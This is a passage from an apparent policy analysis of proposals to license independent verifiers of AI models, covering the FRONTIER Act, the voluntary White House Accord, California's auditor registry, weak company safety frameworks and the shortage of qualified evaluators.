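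The developer appoints its own evaluators. It can go without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds no one qualified. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help increase their number.

### The bill in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have an under secretary in the Commerce Department license and oversee IVOs (Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

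According to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require large developers to have a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, including when the company uses a model internally. A compliance audit can't determine this, because a developer may fully comply with a framework that is inadequate.

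The Commerce Department would write the rules on IVOs' funding, conflicts of interest and assessments, and decide when they lose their licences. But as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the only basis for the new under secretary's position is a single line in the bill's definitions. The chain of oversight would then end at an office that the bill gives many duties but barely describes.

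Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November that would establish an Office of AI Security within the department, expand independent verification and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that the revised bill would preserve stronger state laws, some of which the original would have overridden. She had not released the full text when that article appeared on 29 November. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

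If developers choose and pay their IVOs, one of the main problems from Gujarat would remain even with a well-staffed office. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". The threat of losing a licence would discourage this, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, but only if the office inspected enough evaluations to catch it.

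### Promises that nobody can enforce

President Trump has favoured what he calls self-policing. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, which covers both internal and external auditors and leaves room for later regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang.

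The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that signed it can pick an evaluator with close business ties to it, or drop its evaluator next year, without breaking any law. The accord might still help, because six chief executives have publicly accepted the principle of outside review, and journalists can ask each of them which evaluator they have hired.

Developers' own safety frameworks often leave them similar freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, and independent oversight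 was largely missing. Companies have since revised some of these documents.

Vague frameworks also weaken the laws that rely on them. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, an auditor can truthfully report that the company kept its promise no matter what the company did. Stelling and colleagues found that a framework combining the best practice from every company would have scored 54%, so developers could make much firmer promises just by adopting their competitors' best practices.

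Voluntary review can also leave the most important question unanswered. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly verify how effective the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was. The institute is a government body with excellent technical staff, but it also needed the right to test the final version.

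### Is it too early to license evaluators?

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust".

The opposite danger, that registration leads customers to trust auditors too much, may be worse. Auditors must display their state registration numbers in all their advertising, and many customers will probably read the number as a sign of quality. The agency has to state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but few customers will look there. In the label experiments, people gave a system more credit for a certificate that involved no additional testing, and a registration number could have the same effect.

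Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who audit companies' financial statements. That comparison doesn't resolve Bennett's objection, because accountants have the standards she said were missing. The timetable addresses it better, since an earlier version of AB 1405 would have started registration in 2027, but the enacted law starts it in 2029. By then, the same agency should have published its criteria for IVOs under SB 813, which it must review regularly and revise as methods improve.

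Early licensing could also lock in today's testing methods. Fathom (2026) replies that the FRONTIER Act doesn't prescribe a method and would let licensed evaluators compete to improve theirs. But if the first licensed evaluators all use the same kind of test, later applicants will still have a good reason to copy it, even though the statute allows others. The licensing office could reduce this pressure by judging evaluators mainly on how many planted faults they find and letting them choose their methods.

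The concern about incumbents applies to both developers and evaluators. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds answer this concern fairly well for developers, because no start-up spends $10 billion on AI in three years. A new evaluator would have less protection. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, study the market every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry, but the study couldn't require the licensing office to admit anyone.

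### Are there enough people?

The shortage of skilled people is the hardest objection to answer. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now". The field is growing fast. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in funding in August. But new staff need time to gain experience, and an accreditation body would need to hire from the same small group of people as evaluators and developers do.

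A shortage of evaluators also makes it harder to punish a bad one. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four big accounting firms remained. When federal prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters, they settled in 2005 for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. A regulator with only a handful of AI evaluators would have the same fear. It could still penalize evaluators without closing them, by fining them or banning them from one kind of evaluation, and by publishing how often inspectors found serious deficiencies in each evaluator's work.
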